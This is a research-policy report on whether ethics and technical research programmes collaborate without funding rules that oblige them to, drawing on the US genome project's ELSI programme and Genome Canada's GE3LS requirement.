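# Do separately funded ethics and technical research programmes integrate without being made to?

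## What integration means and what would count as forcing it

Governments, charities and companies that fund research on a new technology often also fund research on its ethical, legal and social effects. Academics call this ELSI research, for "ethical, legal and social implications". The name comes from the ethics arm of the US genome programme, the first large example. The two kinds of research often have separate budgets and funding competitions, and the recipients tend to work in different departments.

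A funding body with separate ethics and technical programmes can trust the researchers to find each other when they have reason to, or it can write rules that oblige them to meet. German science policy has a term for each arrangement. *Begleitforschung*, or "accompanying research", examines the social side of a technology in separate projects, while *Integrierte Forschung*, or "integrated research", puts the different disciplines in one team. Smolka and Fisher, in *Technology assessment in science and engineering*, describe how the German research ministry introduced integrated research to move away from accompanying research. Whether such a move is necessary depends on what researchers do when nobody obliges them, and on what counts as integration.

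### Four degrees of integration

In this report, integration means that technical research and ethics or social research affect each other. It has four degrees: contact, joint work, shared output and a changed technical decision.

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry pays engineers to build a wristband that detects falls in older people, and pays sociologists and ethicists to study monitoring in care homes. At the ministry's annual meeting, the engineers hear one of the sociologists speak, and two of them stay behind to argue with her, which counts as contact. Joint work begins when she and one of the engineers spend a month interviewing residents together. If they then write and sign a protocol on who may see a resident's data, the programmes have a shared output. The programmes reach the fourth degree only when the engineers change the device. For example, the engineers might have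 planned to transmit the wearer's location all day, but decide after the interviews to transmit it only when the sensor registers a fall.

This scale is for comparing very different cases. It is not an established measure, and its degrees need not occur in order. For example, an engineer may change a design after reading an article by an ethicist they have never met, and two groups may publish together for years without changing the technology.

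Published definitions of integration differ in how much they require. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015), a survey of methods for bringing social considerations into technical work, sets the strictest standard, under which successful integration "demonstrably changes technical practice". It also cites a looser definition from the political scientist David Guston, for whom integration means creating opportunities for real exchange between the sciences and the humanities, with the aim of building a lasting capacity for reflection. After a good series of workshops, the ministry could claim some success by Guston's standard, but none by the stricter one until the wristband changes. Some definitions also count engineers weighing the social effects of their work without an ethicist, but that is not evidence that two funded programmes have interacted.

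### Six ways of tying programmes together

A forcing mechanism is a rule that makes money, approval or release depend on the two sides working together. The six described here are ordered by how easily a technical team can satisfy them without changing anything, starting with the easiest. This order applies to the rules as written. In practice, a funder may get less from a strong rule it enforces carelessly than from a weak rule it takes seriously.

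The set-aside is at the bottom of the list. It is a fixed share of a technical programme's budget that the funder reserves for ethics or social research. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) lists several. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4% of it for ethical, social, legal and related studies, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology reserve between 2% and 5%. A set-aside compels the funder to spend the money but doesn't require the researchers to work together. The ministry in the example could spend its whole quota on sociologists who never see a wristband. On a strict reading, then, a set-aside is not a forcing mechanism. It belongs on the list because many funders start with it, and because the other rules have little to apply to if nobody has paid for the ethics research.

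In a joint call, two programmes run one funding competition and usually require applicants from both. This requirement forces people to find partners and agree on a proposal before the deadline, but after the award they may split the work into packages and hardly speak until the final report is due. The partnership can be weak even at the start. In *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016) advise social scientists that they must often refuse last-minute invitations to join a grant. Their advice draws on more than 48 researcher-years spent alongside synthetic biologists and engineers.

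A two-investigator eligibility rule requires each project team to name a responsible investigator from each side, so an ethicist and an engineer are both accountable for the money. They decide how much to work together. The wording matters, because a rule that doesn't specify fields can be met by two people from the same one. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, describe a Harvard scheme for medical-imaging grants with a rule of this kind, which required a principal investigator and at least one co-investigator.

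An embedded researcher is an ethicist, social scientist or humanist who works inside a technical team. In one widely used version, called socio-technical integration research, the researcher usually stays for 12 weeks and talks regularly with the scientists about decisions they are making. The conversations follow a grid of four questions: what opportunity for a decision has come up, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are, and what outcomes might follow. A funder that makes such a placement a condition of the grant forces frequent contact, but it cannot make the engineers care about the researcher's questions, and the researcher normally has no vote. If a laboratory arranges a placement because it wants one, the collaboration is voluntary.

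A shared deliverable requires the two sides to produce something together, such as a report, a protocol or a release document. This is the third degree of integration by definition, because they have to agree on a text. They can still do this without changing the technology, and in the weakest version one side writes the document and the other signs it.

The strongest rule is the funding gate, a review that a project must pass before the funder releases its money. A gate can directly change a technical decision, because reviewers can withhold the next instalment until the engineers stop transmitting location all day. The team still chooses how to satisfy the panel, and may do so with a redesign or just a well-written paragraph. A gate can also skip the lower degrees of integration, since ethicists on a review panel may force a change on engineers they have never worked with.

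Most of these rules take effect when researchers apply for funding. Balmer and colleagues argue that both scientists and social scientists should commit to working together before a funder makes the award, and that calls and grants should include those commitments in writing. Their reasoning is sound, because a funder without a gate has little leverage once it has paid out the money.

Shared events and voluntary courses are not forcing mechanisms. A summer school for engineers and ethicists may start friendships that later lead to joint papers, but nobody loses a grant for not attending, and those who attend are likely to be interested already. A compulsory course is a borderline case. If doctoral students cannot graduate, or a team cannot draw its funds, without completing ten hours of ethics, the rule forces contact, but it requires only attendance and perhaps an examination, not joint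 work. The course moves closer to a shared deliverable if its final assignment is a project that students from both sides must complete together.

### What happens when nobody insists

An engineer who would welcome a sociologist's help has to find one, judge whether her work is good and learn whether she has time. This effort can hinder collaboration even within one university. Boudreau and colleagues found that spending ninety minutes in the same room made two Harvard researchers more likely to apply for a grant together. Engineers and ethicists have much less in common, since they publish in different journals and their departments promote them for different achievements. Balmer and colleagues point out that academic institutions generally give less credit for interdisciplinary work than for work within one discipline. The career risk is greatest for junior social scientists whose salaries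 come from grants that natural scientists lead.

Money and standing are unequal as well. If ethics research takes 4% of a programme's budget, the technical side can easily do without it. Balmer and colleagues report that scientists and engineers put less time into understanding social science than social scientists put into understanding science and engineering. Scientists also complain that social-science prose is opaque, but accept that outsiders can't follow their own literature. This is the social scientists' account, and the engineers might give a different one, but it is consistent with the difference in funding.

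Voluntary collaboration may also work, since groups with no common language have cooperated when a task required it. Fisher and colleagues cite the historian Peter Galison's idea of the "trading zone", where different disciplines negotiate terms of exchange to build something like radar or a new particle detector. The engineers with the wristband have a similar practical motive to telephone the sociologist, because a device that residents refuse to wear can't detect their falls. Individual curiosity also helps, and a curious researcher need not retrain in the other field. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish the ability to do a field's work from "interactional expertise", which is fluency in its language, and an ethicist can do a lot with that fluency alone.

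Integration based on mutual need is biased, however, because engineers have much less reason to look for an ethicist who doubts that the project should exist than for one who can help it along.

### Separate or joined

That bias is the main argument for keeping the programmes apart. A sociologist on the wristband team is better placed to suggest an improved wristband than to suggest that the ministry spend the money on night staff. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, see the same danger in the policy of "responsible innovation", which asks researchers to anticipate social effects and involve the public while work is under way. Such a policy can focus more on how to carry out a course already chosen than on which course to choose. Fisher and colleagues, who are sympathetic to integration, report that its critics worry above all about losing critical distance.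 One pair of critics holds that collaboration requires social scientists to be loyal to the future that the technical experts have in mind. Balmer and colleagues want closer collaboration, but they keep a place for outside critique and object to the expectation that social scientists will "get on board" with a project's aims.

Ethics researchers can work on separate projects and still not be independent, because a set-aside comes out of the technical programme's own budget. Dolan and colleagues report the complaint that this shared funding leaves ELSI researchers no choice but to help manufacture public acceptance of the science they study. Separation can also leave good work unread. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, found that the US genome programme's ethics arm supported academic research well but had no clear route for getting the results to policymakers.

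The argument for joining the programmes is that advice is most useful while engineers can still act on it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in 1980, and it is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). Smolka and Fisher call these an information problem and a power problem. An ethicist who writes about the wristband before anyone has built it can only guess how care homes will use it, while a regulator who steps in after the homes have bought fifty thousand of them has to contend with the manufacturer, the managers who reorganised their night shifts around the device, and the families who rely on it. Supporters of integration aim for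 the period in between, which they call the "midstream", when engineers are making design choices every week and few of those choices are yet hard to reverse.

The dilemma supports joined funding only up to a point. An ethicist in the laboratory can influence the design in time, but she cannot predict the technology's effects any better than an ethicist outside it. Collingridge's own remedies mostly concern the technology and the decisions about it. He advised keeping several options open, preferring technologies that still perform acceptably after a mistake, choosing decisions that can be corrected later, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling think the later literature undervalues several of these remedies. They add that knowledge of similar past decisions may be enough to avoid the largest mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will operate. Scholars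 outside the laboratory can collect that knowledge. The case for joined funding is therefore strongest for the many small design choices that only insiders see, and weakest for the question of whether to build the technology at all.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers usually begin measuring integration between two programmes with co-authorship, because publication databases make it easy to count. A joint paper is good evidence of shared output, but the absence of one is poor evidence that people did not collaborate. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about their collaborations and found that about half left no trace in formal publications, while about a third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements. If those two groups do not overlap, co-authorship captures about one collaboration in six. A low count of joint papers between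 ethicists and engineers may therefore hide a fair amount of contact and joint work, though it is still some evidence of separation when the same databases show far more papers within each group than between them.

Dolan and colleagues report that in 2021 the US genome institute allotted ELSI $23 million of its $437 million budget for outside research, a little over 5%. That figure would be the same whether or not the recipients ever spoke to geneticists, so it is evidence of opportunity but not of anything higher on the scale.

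Interviews can provide information that is missing from the numbers, including contact that led nowhere and the reasons people began or stopped working together. They are also the most direct way to ask whether a team would have collaborated without the rule. The answers need careful interpretation, because applicants who found a partner in the week before a deadline have good reason to say that shared ideas brought them together, and social scientists who felt ignored may underestimate the influence they had.

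An observed design change is the best evidence for the fourth degree, but it is the hardest to get because someone has to observe the work before and after the change. Smolka and Fisher describe a case from Fisher's pilot study of the 12-week method. Over a series of conversations, a nanotechnology researcher became aware of contamination and disposal concerns about an experimental catalyst, then replaced it with one that did less environmental harm. The visitor promotes no agenda in this form of the method, so the decision was the researcher's own. The observer in such studies is usually also the person whose presence is thought to have caused the change, which is a reason to want corroboration from the laboratory. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars have looked for results of this kind and found few or none.

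Even a well-documented change does not show whether a rule was necessary. Finding out would require records of technical decisions from two similar programmes, one with the rule and one without.

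## The Human Genome Project's ethics programme in the United States

The Human Genome Project was an international effort from 1990 to 2003 to map and sequence human DNA. Its US sponsors created the first large ethics programme with a guaranteed share of a science budget. For most of the 1990s they paid for ethics research through separate grants, and from 2000 they also built it into particular scientific studies. This allows a rough comparison of the two arrangements under one funder, although genetics changed a great deal in between.

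### How the set-aside began

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the ethics money at a press conference in October 1988. Juengst, a bioethicist, ran the resulting NIH programme from 1990 to 1994. In *Self-Critical Federal Science* (1996), he recalls that Watson was answering a reporter's question, and that the announcement surprised Congress as much as it surprised biomedical researchers.

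In *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*, Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024) think the decision was less spontaneous than it looked. The bioethicist Tom Murray had already asked Congress, at a hearing Watson attended, to support such work. Critics were also warning that the project could revive eugenics, and Watson later said that he had wanted to "preempt the critics".

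Press coverage at the time put the ethics share of the budget at up to 3%. Watson later wrote that less would have looked like tokenism and that he could not then see how to spend more wisely. Dolan and colleagues report that the NIH share reached 5% in 1991 and that in 1993 Congress required it by law to be "not less than 5 percent". The Department of Energy, the project's other US sponsor, committed 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing for setting nothing aside.

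Many scientists resented the expense. Juengst reports that a senior NIH official asked Watson in 1990 why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Some critics of the project suspected that Watson was buying off the people most likely to cause trouble.

### The ELSI hypothesis

Watson and Juengst presented the programme as an experiment, and the idea behind it became known as the "ELSI hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a scientific programme should fund research on its own social effects, because this is the best way to produce informed policy and socially informed science. Karabin and colleagues point out that nobody had settled how to test the hypothesis or measure the outcome. The hypothesis also does not require collaboration, so a programme could satisfy it by funding good books about genetics that geneticists never read.

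NIH set up an ELSI branch with its own grants, and invited applications under nine broad headings, from fairness in insurance to the history of eugenics. Applicants chose their own questions, other academics reviewed the proposals, and a historian or philosopher could win a grant without a partner in a sequencing laboratory. Juengst saw this independence as the researchers' main protection against pressure from the project that funded them. He cites grantees who used it to examine the project itself, including a sociologist who studied how its leaders set priorities and a historian who criticised its conceptual foundations. One geneticist said after a review meeting that he knew of no other federal science programme that funded its own critics.

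Juengst concedes that the programme took the value of genome research for granted, and so could not sponsor a discussion of whether the money would do more good elsewhere. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, agreed that the project was the wrong body to fund an assessment of its own priority.

### What researchers did under separate funding

The programme's first substantial joint work was on cystic fibrosis. People who inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from both parents have the disease, and those with one faulty copy are healthy carriers. After researchers discovered the gene in 1989, doctors could in principle test the whole population for carriers, but they knew little about how people would react to the results or what counselling they would need. Testing was also tied to the politics of abortion, because the results mattered mainly for decisions about having children.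 Karabin and colleagues report that other NIH institutes had failed to fund studies of testing before the ELSI programme co-funded some in 1991.

*Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, a history by Boyer and McEwen, two former directors of the programme, describes seven studies. Staff brought the investigators together in a consortium that met periodically to compare findings and avoid duplication. In 1997, an NIH conference used the results to make recommendations on carrier testing, and two medical colleges based practice guidelines on those recommendations. Boyer and McEwen describe this as the first time ELSI research directly informed clinical policy.

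On the scale used in this report, the consortium achieved joint work and shared output, and it affected what doctors did. However, its technical partners were clinicians and the geneticists who test patients, and its studies did not change how anyone mapped or sequenced the genome. The ELSI programme also did a lot to create the collaboration by choosing a clinical problem, advertising funding for it and convening the grantees.

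A better example of voluntary integration, which nobody planned, is the guidance on research with families. Scientists looking for disease genes often had to recruit large, scattered families, and the federal rules on human research did not cover some of the problems this raised. For example, a researcher might have to decide whether to ask one relative to recruit another, or whether to disguise a family tree before publishing it. Juengst recounts that scientists and members of patient groups raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991, although the questions were not among the programme's priorities. At a second meeting, in 1992, geneticists discovered that their laboratories had answered them differently. NIH then convened geneticists and ethicists to work on guidance, which became a new chapter in the handbook for the boards that approve human research. Several leading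 institutions tightened their policies as soon as they heard that the guidance was coming.

No grant condition obliged the geneticists to attend these meetings. They had a practical problem they could not settle among themselves, and the ELSI programme gave them somewhere to take it. Juengst describes this as the programme's great success and had an obvious interest in doing so, but the handbook chapter is a concrete result.

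The ethics programme first affected the sequencing itself in the mid-1990s. Planners had assumed that the first human sequence would combine DNA from many people, but according to Boyer and McEwen, the planners realised in 1995 that most of the material came from one person. The scientists first thought this hardly mattered, because the sample carried no name. ELSI researchers objected that someone might identify the donor later, exposing relatives as well, and that one person's DNA was a poor symbol of a common human inheritance. NIH and Department of Energy staff then worked with genome researchers on a protocol for recruiting more donors and obtaining proper consent, and issued guidance in 1996.

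This was a changed technical decision, the fourth degree of integration, because the laboratories had to sequence different DNA. Boyer and McEwen call it the ELSI programme's first direct contribution to the daily work of the project's researchers, who had mixed feelings about it because it slowed them down. Staff at the agencies that paid for the sequencing brought it about, rather than two research teams choosing to collaborate, and a laboratory that depends on an agency's money is unlikely to ignore its guidance.

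### The complaint of disconnection

By 1993 the ELSI programme had spent about $20 million, and scientific advisers to the genome project were complaining that it was too disconnected from the science. They thought its members spent much of their time at conferences defining problems and had little influence on policy. Members of Congress also wanted the programme to contribute to policy, and a House committee had concluded in 1992 that it had no process for giving lawmakers timely and independent recommendations. Hanna identified the same weakness three years later.

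These criticisms conflicted. The programme's advisory working group did try to influence policy, and its task force on insurance called for universal access to basic health services. Genome scientists thought this was even further from their concerns. Juengst quotes one who complained that if the group wanted health reform, it should "let Hillary pay for it", referring to Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House's work on the subject. The scientist wanted more scientists on the group and more attention to problems in the laboratory. Meeting that request would have integrated the programme better with genome research but made it less useful to Congress.

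Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, took over from Watson in 1993 and wanted practical results. He used money from the budget of his institute's own laboratories to give the working group two professional staff, and enlarged it to include more clinicians, lay members and genome scientists. Juengst thought the new emphasis on policy hurt the independent grants. He reports that staff had to defend historical and philosophical projects at increasing length even after reviewers had approved them.

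The working group wanted to look beyond medicine. In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which claimed racial differences in IQ scores, and the group prepared a statement on the book's errors and an anthology on behavioural genetics. According to Karabin and colleagues, Collins and his staff argued that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics. They delayed the statement and vetoed the anthology. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, also objected that Collins had added a genome scientist to the group without a nomination or vote. She later wrote that in one funding round, all but one of the funded projects concerned two genes that Collins's research group was studying.

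Andrews resigned in February 1996. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, though Dolan and colleagues quote him as accepting "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced her, asked for the group to be independent of the genome centre and suggested dividing the project's money equally between sequencing and work on its social consequences. The scientific leadership had moved closer to the ethics programme, and the ethics advisers felt they had lost control as a result.

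### Two evaluations

In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to examine the working group. Boyer and McEwen describe this as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues mention another interpretation, that Collins wanted to be rid of a group with its own agenda. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as the NIH genome centre is now called, published the committee's findings in December 1996 as the *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. The findings do not fully support either explanation. The committee found the group's task so broad that it confused people. It also recorded serious concerns about the group's lack of independence and resources, and about staff who failed to share essential information with the group.

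The committee recommended that a smaller body advise on ELSI grants, that NIH coordinate ethics work across its institutes, and that a new committee under the health secretary develop policy. It wanted the grants to stay inside the genome project, arguing that this ensured "a realistic connection" between the ethics research and the science. But none of the three recommendations required ethics grantees to work with genome scientists. The remaining members of the working group resigned in anticipation of the change.

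The smaller body was the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG). Its findings, in NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), cover the programme's first decade, when NIH and the Department of Energy spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects. ERPEG was pleased with the quality of the research and judged the programmes "highly satisfactory" at communicating it to genome scientists. A growing number of geneticists had voluntarily joined ELSI research or policy discussions. But ERPEG also reported "indifference or even hostility" among scientists, which it blamed partly on a lack of exposure to ELSI work. It noted that the annual Cold Spring Harbor meeting on genome sequencing still had no strongly integrated ELSI presence.

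ERPEG mostly recommended voluntary measures, such as more shared meetings. It praised the Department of Energy's annual workshops, which brought together all the ELSI, genetics and genomics researchers the department funded. ERPEG also found that neither agency had an effective system for tracking what grantees published after their grants expired. Partly for that reason, the evidence for the 1990s consists largely of individual cases rather than counts. These cases suggest that separate funding produced plenty of contact, some joint work on clinical problems and a few real changes to research practice. But after a decade and $76 million, collaboration with ethicists was still not a normal part of genome science.

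### Hemochromatosis: ethics research by contract

Drawing on interviews with people involved, Karabin and colleagues trace the embedded approach to the Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study (HEIRS). Hereditary hemochromatosis causes the body to absorb too much iron, which can damage the organs, but regularly removing blood is a simple and effective treatment. When researchers identified a gene for the condition in 1996, supporters of genetic screening thought they had an ideal example because they could find people at risk, treat them cheaply and avoid most of the ethical difficulties of cystic fibrosis.

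The ELSI programme was involved early. In 1997 the programme and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held an expert workshop on whether to screen the population for the mutations. The experts unanimously judged screening premature because they did not know how often people with the mutations became ill, how people would react to the news, or whether insurers and employers would use it against them. Their list of unanswered questions helped NIH design a study.

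Karabin and colleagues date NIH's request for proposals to 1998, while NHGRI dates it to 1999. The ELSI programme and the much larger National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored it jointly, with a budget of about $30 million. This was the first time the ELSI programme had helped to commission research by contract. NIH specified the work and invited teams to bid for it, whereas researchers propose the question for an ordinary grant.

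In the request, NIH asked bidders to determine the feasibility, benefits and risks of screening for hemochromatosis in primary care. It made the ethics research one component of this larger study and fixed three things about it:

- **Questions.** The researchers were to study whether people found genetic screening acceptable, whether they experienced discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families.
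- **Methods.** They were to make quantitative "ELSI assessments", which in practice meant mainly questionnaires that participants filled in themselves.
- **Timing.** They could collect data only during set periods of the clinical study.

As Karabin and colleagues note, the questions concerned the experience of being screened, so the study left out the views of people who might have refused. Its data on insurance discrimination would not have included anyone who avoided screening for fear of losing their health insurance.

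The study ran from January 2000 to January 2006. *Prevalence of iron deficiency in 62,685 women of seven race/ethnicity groups*, a later analysis of its data, gives the enrolment as 101,168 adults at four centres in the United States and one in Canada. *Twenty-Five Years of Contemplating Genotype-Based Hereditary Hemochromatosis Population Screening* summarises an analysis of 2,654 participants, in which changes in general and mental health were similar whatever the genetic result. More than half of those with two copies of the main mutation worried about it, but not enough to harm their health. Another review, *Population Screening for Hereditary Haemochromatosis*, also calls the negative psychological effects minimal. Participants widely accepted screening, and the surveys found no evidence of self-reported genetic discrimination.

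Medical bodies nevertheless advised against screening the general population. Karabin and colleagues attribute this to the study's findings, citing inconclusive evidence on health benefits and risks, and continuing concerns about cost, insurability, the gene's association with race and ethnicity, and the psychological effects of results. They count the advice as a case where embedded ELSI research influenced clinical and public health guidelines.

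That influence is difficult to measure. The two guidelines they cite date from 2005 and 2006, so they could reflect only part of the study's results. The advice also matched what the 1997 workshop had said before the study existed. The survey findings alone were more encouraging than discouraging, and the study's scientists later cited them in support of further clinical use of genomics. It seems fair to say that the ethics component contributed evidence to the decision, but not that it determined the outcome.

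The contract forced contact and joint work, because no team could win the money without an ethics component. It did less to bring about the fourth degree of integration. Karabin and colleagues say that embedded researchers could in theory influence the science as it happened, but they describe no change that the ethics team made to the screening protocol. The most important influence came before the award, when the 1997 workshop helped to define what the study would investigate.

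### HapMap, eMERGE and CSER

Boyer and McEwen say that ethics and technical research were first fully integrated in a different study, the International HapMap Project, which began in about 2001 and catalogued genetic variation in several populations. Geneticists knew that comparing groups by ancestry could encourage racist interpretations. An earlier plan to sample isolated peoples, the Human Genome Diversity Project, had drawn accusations of biopiracy. Most HapMap scientists therefore welcomed ethics researchers, whom the ELSI programme had already funded to study these issues.

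The ethics researchers had more influence in HapMap than in HEIRS. They helped to decide which populations to include and how to name them, and they insisted that the project consult each community before collecting samples, in addition to obtaining individual consent. Their involvement changed the design of a basic science project and slowed it down. Some geneticists found the delays frustrating, but they had a strong reason to accept them, since a hostile community could refuse to provide DNA. HapMap combined a deliberate effort by the funder with a need that the scientists themselves recognised, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

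NHGRI then made ethics research a condition of funding in some large clinical programmes. The Electronic Medical Records and Genomics Network (eMERGE), which ran from 2007 to 2023, linked genetic data with patients' medical records. The Clinical Sequencing Exploratory Research consortium (CSER) began in 2011 and studied the use of genome sequencing in patient care. According to Benowitz's *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, applicants to both had to include a component on the ethical, legal and social issues their research would raise. Congress had already endorsed integration in its 2003 law on nanotechnology.

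The best-documented dispute in CSER concerned incidental findings, such as a risk of one disease discovered while sequencing a patient's genome to explain another. Some ethics researchers wanted doctors to limit which findings they passed on. Some clinicians replied that they had a duty to report anything of potential medical relevance, even to patients who did not want to know. Boyer and McEwen say that the consortium eventually reached a "truce", helped by data on how patients responded. They credit its ethics research with several important revisions to the American College of Medical Genetics' recommendations on incidental findings.

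This is good evidence of joint work and of influence on clinical practice, although it comes from two people who helped run the programme. Boyer and McEwen also mention influential CSER papers on consent, the return of results and electronic health records. They do not count how many of these papers ethics researchers and geneticists wrote together, so the papers show that the ethics researchers were productive but not how often the two groups collaborated on papers.

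CSER also nearly provided a comparison between requiring integration and leaving it optional. The first phase required an ethics component at every site, but the second, which began in 2017, did not. Boyer and McEwen report that many of the collaborations continued. If so, a temporary rule may have created working relationships that outlasted it. However, the second phase required a related component on engaging patients and other interested groups, which gave teams another reason to keep their social researchers. A firmer conclusion would require counting the partnerships that survived at each site and those that formed without the rule.

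### Did embedding narrow the questions?

Karabin and colleagues argue that ethics researchers gave up some of their freedom in exchange for this access. The main purpose of the cystic fibrosis studies was to examine ethical and social problems, whereas these were one component of HEIRS, whose broader aim was to bring genetics into medicine. The ethics researchers in HEIRS could report that participants felt anxious, but they could not effectively ask whether genetic screening was a good idea or who should decide. Karabin and colleagues conclude that embedding constrained ethics researchers' institutional position, topics and methods, and favoured work that helped genomics to advance on its own terms.

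HEIRS supports this argument well, because NIH wrote the restrictions into the request for proposals. It is less clear that embedding was the original cause. In 2000, before HEIRS enrolled anyone, ERPEG had already found that the programme leaned heavily towards narrow, practical studies. It attributed this to the success of targeted competitions for research on cystic fibrosis and cancer, both of which funded ELSI research through separate grants. The programme had neglected broader questions, such as whether it is fair to protect workers with a genetic risk of illness better than those whose risk comes from being born poor. A funder can evidently narrow ethics research by advertising money for specific clinical problems, even without placing anyone in a scientific team.

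The programme's defenders emphasise practical results. Jean McEwen told Benowitz, an NHGRI communications official, that ELSI had most influenced how scientists conduct genomics research. Examples include new approaches to informed consent and national guidelines on sharing genetic data. Some of this came from embedded work, such as the HapMap consultations. But the rules on stored tissue, which are among the most important, came from separate grants and a 1994 workshop. At the workshop, ethics researchers proposed that scientists should go back to donors for consent, or obtain a waiver, before reusing identifiable samples. Many geneticists were furious, but the recommendations later became the basis of standard practice. The record on consent therefore supports ethics research in general more than it supports embedding.

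The two sides are also answering different questions, because researchers could influence guidelines and produce useful findings even if their remit was narrow and they were not free to challenge the programme. On this evidence, embedding worked best for questions that arose inside a study, such as which results to return to patients, and was a poor way to examine whether the study should take place. This is consistent with the case for joined funding in the previous section, but here a funder's specification narrowed the questions, and a different specification could have left room for wider ones. For instance, NIH could have asked the HEIRS team to interview people who refused screening, without moving anyone out of the study.

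### The programme in 2026

Most of the set-aside still goes to research that academics propose for themselves. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* reports a total of $23.53 million for fiscal 2023. Of this, $13.8 million, or 60%, went to research grants initiated by investigators, and about $0.7 million, or 3%, went to embedded research. The smaller figure may understate embedded work because it excludes what large studies spend from their own budgets, and NHGRI now often requires such studies to have an ethics team. Even so, the typical ELSI grant has no built-in scientific partner three decades after the complaint about disconnection.

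NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) describes a staff analysis of more than 600 awards from the programme's 35-year history, which examined the topics, populations and approaches of the funded projects. The working group suggested further analyses of trends over time and between regions. The report does not list collaboration with genome scientists as a subject, although a portfolio this large would be an unusually good place to study it.

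The programme has also become harder for outsiders to follow. By May 2026 NHGRI had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep the site. The working group suggested reaching researchers through professional societies, journal articles and informal "office hours", and thought NHGRI needed to tell them that ELSI funding was still available. These problems affect contact, the first degree of integration, because ethicists and geneticists who might have met through the institute now have fewer ways to hear of each other.

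In the same month, NHGRI proposed to renew its main ELSI competition with only minor changes. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) allows projects of up to five years and encourages applicants to involve communities directly where appropriate. It does not require applicants to work with a genome scientist, so most collaboration is left to the researchers. Genome Canada, by contrast, requires every large genomics project to include social research.

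## Genome Canada's rule that every large project include social research

Genome Canada is a not-for-profit organisation, founded in 2000, that distributes federal money for genomics in health, agriculture, fisheries, forestry, energy, mining and the environment. It calls social research GE3LS, short for genomics and its ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects. Each large applied project must have a GE3LS component, so geneticists who want the money must also plan some social research, unlike under the US set-aside.

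### The rule and what applicants submit

The funding for large projects gives geneticists a strong incentive to include social research. These projects cost between $5 million and $10 million over up to four years, with at least half of the money coming from other sources, according to the *Evaluation of Genome Canada* (2020) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that funds the organisation. Large-scale research accounted for 77% of Genome Canada's funding and co-funding between 2000 and 2019.

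Ontario Genomics, one of the six regional centres that deliver the funding, describes the rule most fully. Every large applied project must include GE3LS research, in which economists, lawyers, ethicists or other scholars from the social sciences and humanities work alongside the geneticists. An earlier federal evaluation (Industry Canada, 2015) describes a looser obligation to take GE3LS issues "into consideration". A plant-breeding team could consider the issues in a page of its application, but would need to recruit someone to research them.

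Genome Canada has supported GE3LS research since its early years, and the component was compulsory by 2014 at the latest, when evaluators finished a study that Industry Canada used. Projects were complying before then. Newswire.ca's *Pan-Canadian collaboration to transform genomic research results into practical applications* mentions GE3LS researchers from all 17 projects in Genome Canada's 2012 health competition.

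Teams had to choose a GE3LS subject early, because when they registered for the 2018 competition in agriculture and fisheries they supplied one set of keywords for the genomics and another for the GE3LS investigation. Génome Québec's *2018 Large-Scale Applied Research Project Competition*, a list of these registrations, shows that one fish-farming team's GE3LS keywords included surveys of users' perceptions, an economic analysis, and chemical and biological tests of water and sediment. Because GE3LS covers environmental questions, a team could apparently meet part of the requirement with more natural science.

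### What the projects did with it

The competitions of 2012, 2014 and 2015 funded 41 large projects worth about $358 million, including co-funding. If they all complied with the rule, each included social research. The department's figures don't show how much money reached the social researchers, because they break down Genome Canada's spending by sector and type of programme, with no separate line for GE3LS.

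One project the department describes concerned rainbow trout in British Columbia. The geneticists sequenced the genome of the province's trout populations and built a tool, WildTroutChip, to identify genetic variation across the species' range. The GE3LS researchers studied the complex regulations that apply to the fish. They also gathered oral histories from 50 Indigenous elders about First Nations' traditional relationship with trout and salmon.

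Both halves of the project produced something useful, and a genetics laboratory would probably not have collected the oral histories on its own. But the department does not say that the elders' accounts affected which trout the geneticists sampled or what they designed the chip to detect. Such an effect was possible, since people whose families have fished a river for generations may know where a population has declined or disappeared. One grant funded both halves, but it is unclear from the department's description whether the two teams did any work together.

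In some other projects, the social researchers had a clearer way to influence the technology. Genome Canada's *Bridging Genomics and Society* (2023) describes PEGASUS-2, which studies prenatal screening for Down syndrome and other chromosomal conditions. Its GE3LS team is examining whether screening for more conditions would be cost-effective and ethically acceptable, which directly affects what the test should look for. In BeeCSI, a project to diagnose the health of honeybees, the GE3LS team works with beekeepers and diagnostic laboratories and consults regulators so that the industry can use the new tools properly. This work mainly helps get a product to its users. Both descriptions come from the funder and cover what the teams set out to do, not what changed as a result.

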